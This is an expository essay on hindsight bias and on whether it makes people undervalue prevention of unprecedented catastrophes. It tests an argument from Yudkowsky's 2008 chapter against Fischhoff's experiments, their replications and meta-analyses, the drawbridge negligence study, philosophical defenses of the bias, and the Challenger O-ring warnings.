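# Hindsight Bias and the Undervaluing of Prevention for Unprecedented Catastrophes

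## What the 2008 chapter argues

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more foreseeable than people who don't. Someone who knows that a bridge collapsed will find the cracks in last year's inspection report alarming, though an engineer who read the report before the collapse may have thought them ordinary. Psychologists have studied the effect in experiments since the 1970s. It also matters in law, because courts often have to decide after an accident whether somebody should have foreseen it.

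Some writers on catastrophic risk argue that if past disasters look more predictable than they were, people misjudge what it would have taken to prevent them, and then undervalue the prevention of unprecedented catastrophes. These are disasters of a kind or size that has not occurred in recorded experience, such as one caused by artificial intelligence. The argument grew out of a few paragraphs in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Palo Alto. The paper is chapter 5 of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection of essays on threats to civilization and human survival.

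The chapter applies the "heuristics and biases" program, the experimental study of reproducible errors in human reasoning, to people who assess existential risks. It has ten short sections on particular errors and their effects. Near the end, Yudkowsky acknowledges that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet existed, so he extrapolates his claims about catastrophes from experiments on other subjects.

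### The section on hindsight bias

In Section 5.3, which is about a page long, Yudkowsky defines hindsight bias by comparing two groups. Subjects who know how an uncertain event turned out (outcome knowledge) rate that outcome as much more predictable than subjects who had to predict it without that knowledge (a foresight judgment).

Yudkowsky then describes two experiments. In the first, students read about a little-known war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas, and those told that it had ended in a particular way rated that outcome as more probable than the other students did. (Yudkowsky credits this experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth in 1975, but it comes from a paper that Baruch Fischhoff published alone that year.) In the second, a mock trial by Kamin and Rachlinski, people who knew that a flood had happened were much more likely to call a city negligent for failing to guard against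 it.

Yudkowsky ends the section by arguing that, when we look back at history, "we vastly underestimate the cost of preventing catastrophe". His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a seal called an O-ring lost its flexibility in the cold. There had been warning signs about the O-rings, but nobody knew beforehand that these were the warnings that mattered, so preventing the disaster would have meant attending to every warning that looked equally severe.

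As Yudkowsky reports them, the two experiments measured judgments of likelihood and blame, and no participants estimated what prevention would have cost. The inference from likelihood to cost is therefore his own, and he supports it only with the Challenger example.

### The cost of a general policy

Yudkowsky's draft of August 2006, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, has nearly the same text as the chapter. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Hindsight bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reused the passage and added a step missing from the chapter's argument. He wrote that engineers could have prevented the Challenger disaster, but only through a general policy "much more expensive than just fixing the O-Rings". Such a policy means acting on every warning that looks equally serious beforehand, not only on the one that proved right.

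To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agency has a hundred equally serious-looking warnings on file, and each costs a million dollars to resolve. Only one is real, but nobody can yet tell which, so being sure of catching it means resolving all of them, for a hundred million dollars. After the disaster, people forget the ninety-nine false alarms and think prevention would have cost one million.

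Yudkowsky reasons in the same way about the attacks of September 11, 2001. He supposes that any minor warnings of them came among minor warnings of many other things. He argues that people learn overly specific lessons when they do not see the cost of the general policy. After the attacks, the US Federal Aviation Administration banned box-cutters from airplanes, as if the failure had been to overlook that one precaution. In his view, people miss the lesson that effective caution is very expensive, because it has to cover problems that look less obvious now than past problems do in hindsight. Yudkowsky also discusses the box-cutter ban in the chapter, one section after Challenger, but there he attributes the narrow lessons directly to hindsight bias and does not mention cost.

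A reader objected in the comments that organizations make avoidable mistakes, and that people can be too quick to dismiss criticism as hindsight. Yudkowsky answered that following up every warning of equal apparent severity would have been prohibitively expensive, especially since nobody could know that terrorism would be the danger of the decade. It might have been an asteroid, a supervirus from a home laboratory, runaway greenhouse warming or "unFriendly AI". Another reader pointed to evidence that officials in charge of preventing terrorism had worried about something much like the attacks, and that their superiors had ignored them. Yudkowsky asked which fifty other things those officials had worried about.

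The argument depends on how many equally serious worries were on the list. If there were fifty, the general policy of acting on all of them is expensive and the critics are suffering from hindsight bias, but if there were only three, the policy is affordable and the critics have a point. Yudkowsky assumes that the list was long, but does not count the warnings in any actual case in either the post or the chapter.

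### Availability and events that have never happened

Section 5.3 deals only with disasters that happened. The discussion relevant to those that have not is in section 5.2, on availability, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky begins with a standard demonstration, in which most people wrongly guess that more English words start with R than have R as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter.

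The same habit distorts estimates of risk. In a 1978 study he cites, people judged that accidents kill as many people as disease does, when disease kills about sixteen times as many. A follow-up found that such errors closely tracked the coverage of deaths in two newspapers, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89.

The chapter's main evidence on rare disasters comes from flood plains, where people decline flood insurance even when subsidies push its price far below a fair one. The geographer Robert Kates suggested in 1962 that residents are "very much prisoners of their experience" who cannot picture a flood that has never occurred and treat the worst recent flood as the upper limit of what they need to worry about. Dams and levees can increase the average yearly loss. They reduce the number of floods, but people feel safe and take fewer precautions, so the floods that do come cause much more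 damage.

Yudkowsky infers from this that people do not use their experience of small hazards to reason about larger ones they have never experienced. In the section's last sentence, he writes that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never encountered such an event. A footnote adds a possible near miss, the eruption of the Toba supervolcano around 73,000 BCE. It may have left only a few thousand survivors, but nobody remembers it because it happened long before writing.

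This is the chapter's most direct statement about unprecedented catastrophes. It is hedged with "may" and is based on the availability heuristic, not hindsight bias.

### Black Swans and unrewarded prevention

Section 5.4 is about Black Swans, a term it takes from the trader and essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb. A Black Swan is a rare event with very large effects that past experience did not lead people to expect. *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to Taleb's book *The Black Swan*, adds to the definition that people make up explanations afterward that make the event seem predictable, so hindsight bias is part of what the term means.

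Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with an imaginary investment that has a 98% chance of earning $10 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000. The average loss is $10.20 per round (0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000 = −$10.20), yet after twenty rounds about two thirds of investors would have seen only gains. His real example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its founders, which had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own capital. In 1998 the markets moved in a way that had a negligible probability under the fund's model, which was built on past data, and the fund lost more than $500 million in one day.

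Yudkowsky argues that people who wrongly believe the past was predictable conclude that the future is too. He supports this with a passage in which Fischhoff argues that people use past events to test their ideas about how the world works. If they forget how much those events surprised them, the test is too easy and they see little reason to change their minds. For example, a fund manager who remembers the last crash as foreseeable will keep using a model that failed to predict it.

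The section closes with a quotation from Taleb on why it is hard to motivate people to prevent Black Swans. The cost of a precaution is easy to calculate, but it is hard to tell whether the precaution worked or no accident was coming anyway. Job assessments may therefore favor visible heroism over quiet prevention. Taleb's prologue illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a legislator passes a law requiring locked, bulletproof doors in every cockpit from September 10, 2001. The September 11 attacks never happen. Airlines resent the expense, pilots find the doors a nuisance, and voters, who see only a wasteful rule, may well vote the legislator out.

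This claim is also about undervalued prevention, but the cause differs from the one in section 5.3. Voters see how much the prevention cost but can't see what it achieved. There was no disaster, so they have not misjudged how foreseeable one was.

Taleb (2004) had already put the two ideas side by side in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*. He criticized the official commission on the September 11 attacks for looking too closely at the details of one event, being too ready to find negligence, and working within a system of rewards unsuited to prevention. His reasoning about negligence is close to Yudkowsky's about cost. He argued that vigilance has limits, and that any lapse should be compared with the normal rate of lapses across all the events that were possible at the time, including those that never happened. The government may have been directing its effort at other dangers, with results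 that nobody could see.

### The extended argument

The longer argument draws on all three sections. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Once people know an outcome, it looks more foreseeable than it was.
2. So the cost of having prevented it looks too small.
3. So people expect the next danger to announce itself as clearly as past ones seem to have done.
4. So they pay too little to prevent what has no precedent and gives no clear warning.

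Yudkowsky states the first two claims in section 5.3, the first as an experimental finding and the second as an inference from it. He states only part of the third. In section 5.4 he writes that people take the future to be predictable, and in the 2007 post he writes that they fail to learn how much less obvious present problems are. He does not quite say in either place that people expect a clear warning, or that they wait for one before acting.

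In section 5.11, Yudkowsky considers why more people are not doing something about a given existential risk. He gives roughly ten possible answers, without ranking them. One is that people overestimate how predictable the past was, and so underestimate how much the future will surprise them. Another is that they do not realize how hard it is to prepare without hindsight. Others include overconfidence, the influence of films and the fact that no one remembers an extinction. This is the closest he comes to linking hindsight bias to too little spending on prevention, but he does not claim that the bias by itself causes it, so a reader has to supply that step.

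The argument also has a gap, because Section 5.3 is about the cost of carrying out prevention, while the fourth step is about its value. That value depends on how much harm prevention averts and how likely the harm was. Someone who underestimates the cost but judges the value correctly will overestimate how worthwhile prevention is and should want more of it. Taken alone, the second step therefore counts against the conclusion. The conclusion requires the third step and an assumption that people treat the lack of a clear warning as a sign of safety.

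Even if the argument is sound, it leaves open whether any particular danger is real. Yudkowsky makes this point in section 5.12, where he warns readers against winning disputes by accusing opponents of bias. Estimating the yearly chance of an asteroid strike, for example, requires studying astronomy and the historical record rather than psychology.

Section 5.3 does not mention artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky lists it in the comments on the 2007 post among dangers that might have come instead of terrorism. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) aim to extend the chapter to advanced AI. They follow section 5.2 in using availability to explain why people might underestimate unprecedented global risks, including those from AI, since no one can recall an event that wiped out humanity.

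## What experiments show about known outcomes

The first step of the argument is that an outcome looks more foreseeable to people who know it happened. Fischhoff began testing this in his doctoral dissertation at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, a later collection of his papers, he names Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor as a strong influence. He reads it as showing how hindsight led people to blame the US naval commander for missing signals that noise had hidden before the attack. Fischhoff wanted experimental tasks that would demonstrate this error and separate it from what people can legitimately learn from finding out what happened.

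### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on one of four events they were unlikely to know: the Gurkha war that Yudkowsky describes, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two cases from psychotherapy. The passage on the war mentioned that the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but were brave fighters on ground that suited them.

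Each passage came with four possible outcomes. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with no peace settlement and a stalemate with one. One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage plus a final sentence stating that one of the outcomes had occurred. Each of these groups was told a different outcome, so three of the four received false information. All the students then used the passage to estimate the probability of each outcome, with the four estimates totaling 100%, and rated how relevant each fact in the passage had been. Because students were randomly assigned to the versions, the added sentence probably caused any consistent difference between the groups.

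All four events had already happened, so even the uninformed students were not strictly making predictions. Fischhoff mentions five other experiments in which setting an event in the past rather than the future did not change how likely people thought its outcomes were.

Experiment 1 used two of the events twice, with different students, which made six runs and 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than students who had read only the passage, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students who had read only the passage gave a British victory over the Gurkhas a probability of 33.8%, while those who had also read that it happened gave it 57.2%. False reports also raised estimates, from 21.3% to 38.4% for a Gurkha victory, which did not happen.

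The rise for British victory is the largest of the 24, so it overstates the typical effect. Fischhoff printed figures for only four of the six runs, and the rises in those four average 13.5 points. The overall average is 10.8, so the other two runs must have averaged only about 5. Those two repeated the war and the riot with different students, so the size of the effect varied considerably even with the same material.

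Fischhoff used the term "creeping determinism" for the tendency to see reported outcomes as having been relatively inevitable. However, only 2.1% of the students who had read an outcome gave it a probability of 100%, and most still thought things could have gone differently.

The added sentence also changed which facts seemed to matter. One fact in the war passage was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students rated its relevance 5.78 if they had read that the British won, 4.11 if they had read that the Gurkhas won, and 4.28 if they had read no outcome. This result may be the more useful one for the argument about catastrophes, because Yudkowsky's Challenger example assumes that a disaster makes one warning stand out from many others. Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter making the same point about Pearl Harbor, that after the event a signal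 is "always crystal clear".

Students in Experiment 1 who were told an outcome answered with everything they knew, so their higher estimates may reflect something they learned from the result rather than a misjudgment of what was foreseeable. Experiment 2 tested foresight more directly by asking eighty statistics students at the University of the Negev to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They read the same four events, each with an outcome attached. If they could disregard the outcome, their answers should have matched those of the uninformed students in Experiment 1. Instead, they gave the reported outcome a higher probability in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, and the instruction to disregard it made hardly any difference.

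In Experiment 3, 94 students guessed how students at other universities, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Only some of the 94 had read an outcome themselves. In 14 of 16 comparisons, those who had read an outcome guessed higher estimates for it than those who had not, by 8.7 points on average. A commission of inquiry is in a similar position to the students who had read an outcome, because it knows about the disaster and has to work out how things looked to officials who did not.

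Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, in *"I knew it would happen"* (1975), studied people's memories of predictions they had actually made, whereas the students in the experiments above read about events in which they had no part. According to Fischhoff's summary, the subjects made their predictions just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, estimating the chances of events such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao or visiting Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

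Many events that these subjects had judged extremely unlikely or impossible did take place. Afterward, they remembered having judged almost none of them that way, so they had lost most of the evidence that the trips had surprised them. Fischhoff later warned in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that, in the extreme, seeing the past as free of surprises could lead to a future full of surprises.

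### The Gurkha study in Yudkowsky's chapter

Besides giving the wrong citation, the chapter's account of the Gurkha study mistakenly combines the task from one experiment with the result of another. Yudkowsky writes that the students gave the probabilities they "would have predicted", which was the task in Experiment 2. He then reports that every group that knew an outcome rated it substantially higher than any other group did, but that result comes from Experiment 1, in which the students had a different task.

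For the Gurkha war, the two experiments came out very differently. The figures are average probabilities in percent:

| Outcome | Experiment 1: read no outcome | Experiment 1: read that it happened | Experiment 2: read no outcome | Experiment 2: read that it happened, tried to disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 | 29.4 | 29.8 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 | 23.5 | 21.7 |
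| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 | 34.7 | 31.9 |
| Stalemate with settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 | 12.4 | 21.2 |

When students had to say what they would have predicted, reading that an outcome had happened clearly raised the probability they gave it only for the stalemate with a settlement. The probability hardly changed for British victory and fell for the other two outcomes. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won even gave British victory a higher probability (38.0%) than students who had read that the British won.

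Fischhoff saw no reason for the weak result other than sampling error. The groups that had read an outcome had only 15 to 20 members each. The two halves of the table also come from different students, English speakers in Jerusalem on the left and Hebrew speakers at the Negev on the right. The chapter illustrates the finding with the Gurkhas, the one event in Experiment 2 for which it largely failed. The finding does not depend on that event, because the estimated probability of the reported outcome rose by almost 12 points on average for the other three.

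Yudkowsky's 2007 post gives the same account, and two readers noticed that it cites the wrong paper. Sebastian Hagen searched the cited paper, by Fischhoff and Beyth, and found no mention of the Gurkhas. Paul Crowley then posted the abstract of the right paper. Neither mentioned that the post also mixes up the two experiments.

### Replications

Later researchers have tried to repeat Experiment 2. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) ran a very close replication with 890 people and found clear bias, with an average effect size (d) of 0.60. The effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.60 means that about 73% of people who know an outcome rate it higher than the average person who doesn't, compared with 50%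 if there were no bias.

Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), in which people predict how likely a scientific result is to occur again if researchers repeat the study. Among 608 people, knowing the first result raised these estimates too, with an average d of 0.40.

In a Brazilian replication, *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) repeated Experiment 2 with 431 people but found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. When they combined all their comparisons, d was 0.12, or about 55% on the same scale, with a reported 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37. The interval is not centered on 0.12 and it excludes zero, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. Even its upper end is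 well below the 0.60 that Chen and colleagues found.

The replication atlas of FORRT, an organization that promotes open research, lists a second failed replication, Pinto's *Replication and extension of Fischhoff (1975)* from 2024. Like the study by Seda and colleagues, it looked for a link between hindsight bias and symptoms of depression, and it states its main result in almost the same sentence. The two may be reports of one project. If so, the atlas counts the same failure twice, and the correct count is one failure and one success.

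It's hard to say why the Brazilian result differs. The sample was much larger than Fischhoff's, so chance is not a good explanation. The translation, the choice of participants or the unfamiliar events may have mattered, but the published results do not separate their effects. The failure is a reason to doubt that Fischhoff's vignettes produce a strong effect everywhere. It is weaker evidence against the bias in general, which many other researchers have studied with other materials.

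### How large the effect is

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies, 12 of them unpublished, and found an average effect size of d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). At that size, about 65% of people who know an outcome rate it as more likely than the average person who does not know it. In Fischhoff's first experiment, slightly over 70% did.

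An earlier meta-analysis, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found an effect of similar size. Across 122 studies, the correlation between knowing an outcome and rating it as likely was 0.17, which equals a d of about 0.35 for groups of equal size. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham called the effect small and thought the bias might be less worrying than the literature assumed. They estimated that the share of people who would make a different decision because of it ranged from none to a maximum of between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

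These averages do not fit well with Yudkowsky's statement that people rate a known outcome as "much" more predictable. The typical effect is real but modest. It could still be important when many people judge the same event or when a small difference in judgment would change a decision, and Christensen-Szalanski and Willham agree that an effect of this size sometimes matters in practice.

The average effect of 0.39 may be too high for disasters. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the length of a river. They also found smaller effects when the outcome was good or bad than when it was neutral. A catastrophe is a real event with a bad outcome, so both findings suggest a below-average effect. But few bad outcomes in psychology experiments are nearly as severe as a catastrophe, and the trend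 may not hold at that severity.

Almanac questions may produce large hindsight effects partly because people learn from the answers. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (2025) describes experiments from 2023 in which people learned the true values for some objects and then misremembered their earlier estimates for other objects of the same type. Their estimates for new objects also improved. Someone who learns the populations of a few countries gets a better sense of how large countries are, and may then forget how poor their earlier guesses were. People can learn less general knowledge of this kind from a single unfamiliar disaster, so results from almanac questions are a weak guide to hindsight bias about such an event.

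The bias is also hard to remove. In the studies Guilbault and colleagues collected, attempts to reduce it did not lead to smaller effects overall. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) are more hopeful about one method, having people think of other causal explanations for what happened. The two findings are compatible, since one method can work even if many methods averaged together show no benefit.

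### Surprising outcomes

An unprecedented catastrophe would surprise most people, so the argument works only if the bias holds for outcomes that hardly anyone expected. At first sight, Fischhoff's data support this, because the less likely an outcome had seemed, the more a report of it changed people's estimates.

He measured this with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. On average, telling people that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. For the riot outcome that had seemed least likely, the average estimate rose from 11.2% to 30.6%, multiplying its odds by 3.5. The estimate for the outcome that had seemed most likely rose from 43.8% to 50.8%, multiplying its odds by only 1.3.

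But none of Fischhoff's outcomes was very unlikely. The lowest average estimate from uninformed students was 6.3%, for an outcome in one of the therapy cases. Students who had read that this outcome happened gave it an average of 12.3%. A danger that people put at one in a thousand, or have never thought of, is far outside this range. Fischhoff's students also saw all four outcomes listed and had to consider each one before estimating its probability, which people rarely do for a Black Swan.

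One study surveyed the same people before and after a real disaster. Verplanken and Pieters (1988), in *Individual differences in reverse Hindsight bias*, asked 212 people for probability estimates about nuclear power two months before the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986. Five months after the accident, the same people gave estimates of the same kind in hindsight, and these were lower than their original ones. This is reverse hindsight bias, in which an outcome seems less foreseeable after it happened than it did before.

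The reversal appeared only among people who scored low or medium on "need for cognition", a measure of how motivated someone is to think things through. People who scored high gave two sets of answers that agreed more closely, which Verplanken and Pieters take as a sign that they remembered their earlier answers better.

The study is weaker evidence about disasters than it first appears, because participants had estimated the probability of many casualties from the use of nuclear power in the Netherlands, and Chernobyl is in Ukraine. Someone who saw a Soviet reactor explode while Dutch plants kept running might well have concluded that the event they had estimated had not happened. Remembering a lower estimate would then be ordinary hindsight bias, like that Fischhoff and Beyth found for events that failed to occur during Nixon's trips. The figures in the abstract are consistent with both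 readings.

Mazursky and Ofir (1990), in *I could never have expected it to happen*, argued more generally that hindsight bias can reverse. In their three experiments, people who experienced a very unexpected outcome recalled their earlier judgments as further from that outcome than they had actually been. They told themselves that they could never have seen it coming, rather than that they had known it all along.

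Mark and Mellor (1994), in *we don't expect it happened*, rejected this interpretation for three reasons. The participants had rated the quality of products, while the evidence for hindsight bias comes from ratings of how likely something was. The results, especially in the first two experiments, could also be a contrast effect, in which something looks worse next to a very good example and better next to a very bad one. Participants may also have marked similar products down to make one product look superior. On any of these accounts, the ratings would show the same pattern even if nobody had misjudged how foreseeable anything was.

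The first objection seems the most serious for the argument about catastrophes. A customer who is astonished by a good product and remembers expecting a poor one is judging quality, which is very different from judging whether a reactor accident or a financial crash was foreseeable.

Mazursky and Ofir published a reply in 1996, then three more experiments in *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?* (Ofir and Mazursky, 1997). In those experiments, the usual bias appeared when surprise was low or moderate and reversed when surprise was high. This would explain why Fischhoff saw no reversal, since his outcomes were unlikely but not astonishing.

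Ofir and Mazursky's explanation builds on the one Fischhoff preferred in 1975. He suggested that people fit an outcome into what they already know as soon as they hear of it, so easily that they don't notice their view of the past has changed. He also compared hindsight to solving a maze backward from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have gone wrong. Ofir and Mazursky argue that strong surprise interrupts this process. People notice the gap between the outcome and what they knew before, so they look for an explanation and can no longer absorb the outcome without effort.

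*The Role of Surprise in Hindsight Bias* presents a later model that describes three ways surprise could reduce or reverse the effect. People may infer from the feeling itself that they can't have expected the outcome. Surprise may also prompt them to deliberately try to make sense of what happened. It may also slant that attempt by bringing to mind facts that fit with having been surprised and by leading people to test their ideas against what they had expected.

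The second route could also have the opposite effect, because an outcome may come to look foreseeable once people find an explanation for it. A disaster that seemed unthinkable on the day it happened could look obvious a year later, after an official inquiry has clearly explained its causes. Testing this would require asking the same people about the same disaster several times, starting before it happened. Verplanken and Pieters came close to such a test, but they measured only once after the accident and asked about a different country.

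## What prevention would have cost

People may overestimate how foreseeable past disasters were without underestimating what prevention would have cost. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), the mock trial study that Yudkowsky cites, came closest to testing whether the first error leads to the second. It gave one precaution a known price and compared how people judged it before and after a flood.

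### The drawbridge experiment

American courts often decide negligence with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is liable if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Jurors must estimate P as it stood before the accident, setting aside the fact that the accident happened.

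Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates each listened to a half-hour tape, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Twenty-five heard a committee hearing on whether the city should pay an operator to watch the bridge through the winter, when ice and debris could jam under it and flood the land upstream. The other 51 heard a trial. The city had decided against an operator, a barge and ice had blocked the river, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The testimony was almost identical in both versions. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past sixty years, though never the height of the bridge, and witnesses disagreed about how often boats broke loose in winter.

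An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so hiring an operator was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. At the hearing, 6 of 25 students (24%) chose to hire one. At the ordinary trial, 15 of 26 (58%) found the city liable for not hiring one. The judge warned the remaining 25 jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine other ways events could have gone, but 14 of them (56%) still found the city liable.

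The verdicts changed much more than the probabilities did. The averages that Kamin and Rachlinski report for each side of the decision imply an overall mean estimate of about 9% for the hearing and 13% for the trials. This four-point difference was enough to turn a minority into a majority because the 10% threshold lay between the two means. The estimates also clustered on either side of 10%, so some students may have chosen a verdict first and then a number to match it, as Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge.

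The study had so few students that the size of the effect is uncertain. The gap between the hearing and the two trials is 33 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 54. Part of the gap may come from the change of setting, since a trial, unlike a planning meeting, invites people to assign blame. Kamin and Rachlinski answer that they told everyone to decide by the probability alone, and that the probability estimates rose too. That answer is reasonable, but weaker if students chose their probability estimates to fit their verdicts.

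Yudkowsky concludes from the third group that judges cannot simply instruct juries to avoid the bias. Fifty-one jurors are too few to establish that, because the study could easily have missed a twenty-point drop in the share of liability verdicts. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, had more success by giving the warning before people read about the case. His 132 online participants read about either a political rally that led to two killings or a prank that caused a heart attack. The warning cut their average estimate of how likely the harm had been from 56.0% to 41.9%. But no group judged the cases without knowing the outcome, so the warning may have corrected the bias or simply lowered every estimate, perhaps too far.

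The drawbridge experiment could not test whether hindsight makes prevention look cheaper, because both sides in the trial had agreed on the operator's price. Knowing about the flood could raise the estimated probability of a flood (P), and so make the precaution look more valuable, but it could not lower the precaution's cost (B).

The participants also judged a single precaution on its own. A memo in the evidence listed car accidents and boat collisions among the dangers of the new bridge, along with flooding. A city that took precautions against all of them would presumably have spent more than $100,000. Yudkowsky claims that people overlook this larger cost in hindsight, but the experiment included no question about it.

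### Are these judgments mistakes?

Kamin and Rachlinski treat the higher estimates at the trial as a bias. Yudkowsky cites Sanchirico's *Finding Error* (2003) for the point that hindsight bias matters in court, but the article mainly criticizes how legal scholars use the idea. Sanchirico agrees that it is irrational to let an outcome change your view of what you would have predicted without it. Judging other people is different, because they may have known things that you don't and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal them. A manufacturer usually knows its product better than a juror does. An accident is some evidence that the product was dangerous, and so also some evidence that the manufacturer knew.

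He illustrates this with two urns of 100 balls. One holds 75 red and 25 black balls, and the other holds the reverse. An experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, shows one ball from it to Group 1 only, and puts the ball back. Group 2 has to guess what Group 1 now believes, and should think it 50% likely that the ball was red. The experimenter then draws a second ball in front of everyone, and it is red. The urn is now 75% likely to be the mostly red one, so the chance that Group 1 also saw a red ball rises to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%. Group 2's best estimate of the probability that Group 1 gave the mostly red urn before the second draw should therefore rise from 50% to about 56%. Group 2 is right to use the outcome to revise its view of what Group 1 believed earlier.

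In the drawbridge trial, a juror could reasonably suppose that the city knew more about what might jam under the bridge than came out in testimony, because the city had built and run it. Sanchirico does not claim that this explains the whole gap. Jurors may make a justified adjustment and an unjustified one at the same time, and the experiment cannot separate them.

On Sanchirico's account, an outcome tells jurors nothing more once they have all the information the defendant had. Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that it still can. He defines hindsight bias as follows:

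P(ES(H) > t | H) > P(ES(H) > t)

Here H is a hypothesis, such as that the river will flood, and ES(H) is how strongly the evidence available beforehand supported it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold t marks strong support, and P is the probability that you, looking back, give to the statement in brackets. You show hindsight bias if you are more confident that the earlier evidence strongly supported H when you know that H came true than when you don't. Hedden also gives a version without a threshold, in which your average estimate of ES(H) is higher once you know H.

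His first reason for calling this rational, like Sanchirico's, is that the outcome is a clue to evidence you haven't seen. His second reason applies even if you have seen all the evidence, because you can still be unsure what it shows. Suppose you are analyzing data on a chemical and a rare cancer, and have forgotten how to write one step of the formula. One way of writing it gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. You have no idea which is right, so you put the chance at 50%. If you then learn that the person did get cancer, you should be nearly certain that 99.9% was the right answer, and that the data had pointed strongly to cancer all along.

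Hedden allows that people may adjust too much, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken replied in 2024 that psychologists often recognize both of Hedden's points and account for them when designing and interpreting experiments, so ample evidence of a real bias remains. Fischhoff's third experiment is a fair test of the dispute. His students guessed the answers of other students who had read only the same short passage. Those other students had no hidden evidence, so Hedden's first reason cannot apply. The second might justify some adjustment, but it's hard to say whether it would justify the nine points that Fischhoff found.

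The philosopher Kevin Dorst extends the defense to people's memories of their own opinions. In *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, he argues that people are often unsure how confident they were. Someone who said 60% might, on reflection, have really been at 55% or 70%. If they trust their own judgment, they should expect their confidence to have been higher in things that turned out true. Learning that an event e happened should then raise their estimate of how likely they had thought it:

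E(P(e) | e) > E(P(e)) if and only if Cov[P(e), 1ₑ] > 0

P(e) is the person's original probability, E is their best estimate of it, and 1ₑ equals 1 if e happened and 0 if it didn't. A positive covariance means the person expects the original probability to be higher when e is true. The result follows because the covariance equals the probability of e multiplied by the difference E(P(e) | e) − E(P(e)), so any disagreement has to be about whether the assumptions describe real people.

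Readers of the post objected that someone who forecast 60% should still say 60% when asked later what their forecast was. A forecaster who adjusts the number after seeing the result will make their record look better than it was. Another reader denied that people have a "real" opinion behind the number they give. Dorst answered that the adjustment causes overestimation only if the first number accurately reported what the person thought. He also conceded that people may adjust too much, and that they should not adjust at all when they know exactly what their earlier probability was.

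For disasters, the objection seems right wherever a written record exists. If an engineer wrote down a belief in a memo, nobody has to infer it from the explosion. Where records are missing, though, a disaster is some evidence that the warning of it was stronger than the others on file. If it was, officials could have picked it out without acting on every other warning, and prevention would have been cheaper than Yudkowsky supposes.

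### The warnings before Challenger

Checking Yudkowsky's claim about Challenger requires knowing how severe the warning about the O-rings looked beforehand and how many others were like it.

In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that engineers had objected to the design of the booster joints for years. In a 1977 test, the metal parts of a joint bent apart under pressure, although the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected them to press together. A NASA memo of January 1978 called better sealing "mandatory" to prevent hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". A second memo a year later called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". In December 1982, NASA moved the joint into its most serious category, Criticality 1, after tests showed that the second O-ring might not work as a backup. NASA listed the effect of a failure as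 the loss of the mission, vehicle and crew.

The Commission already knew which part had failed when it looked for these documents, which are damning in hindsight. Its chapter on the joint does not compare them with the sternest memos about engines, fuel tanks or landing gear. In March 1983, NASA waived its requirement for a backup so that the shuttle could keep flying with the joint as it was. L. Michael Weeks, who approved the waiver, told the Commission that people had felt the booster was "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". If he remembered correctly, the warning did not stand out to senior managers at the time.

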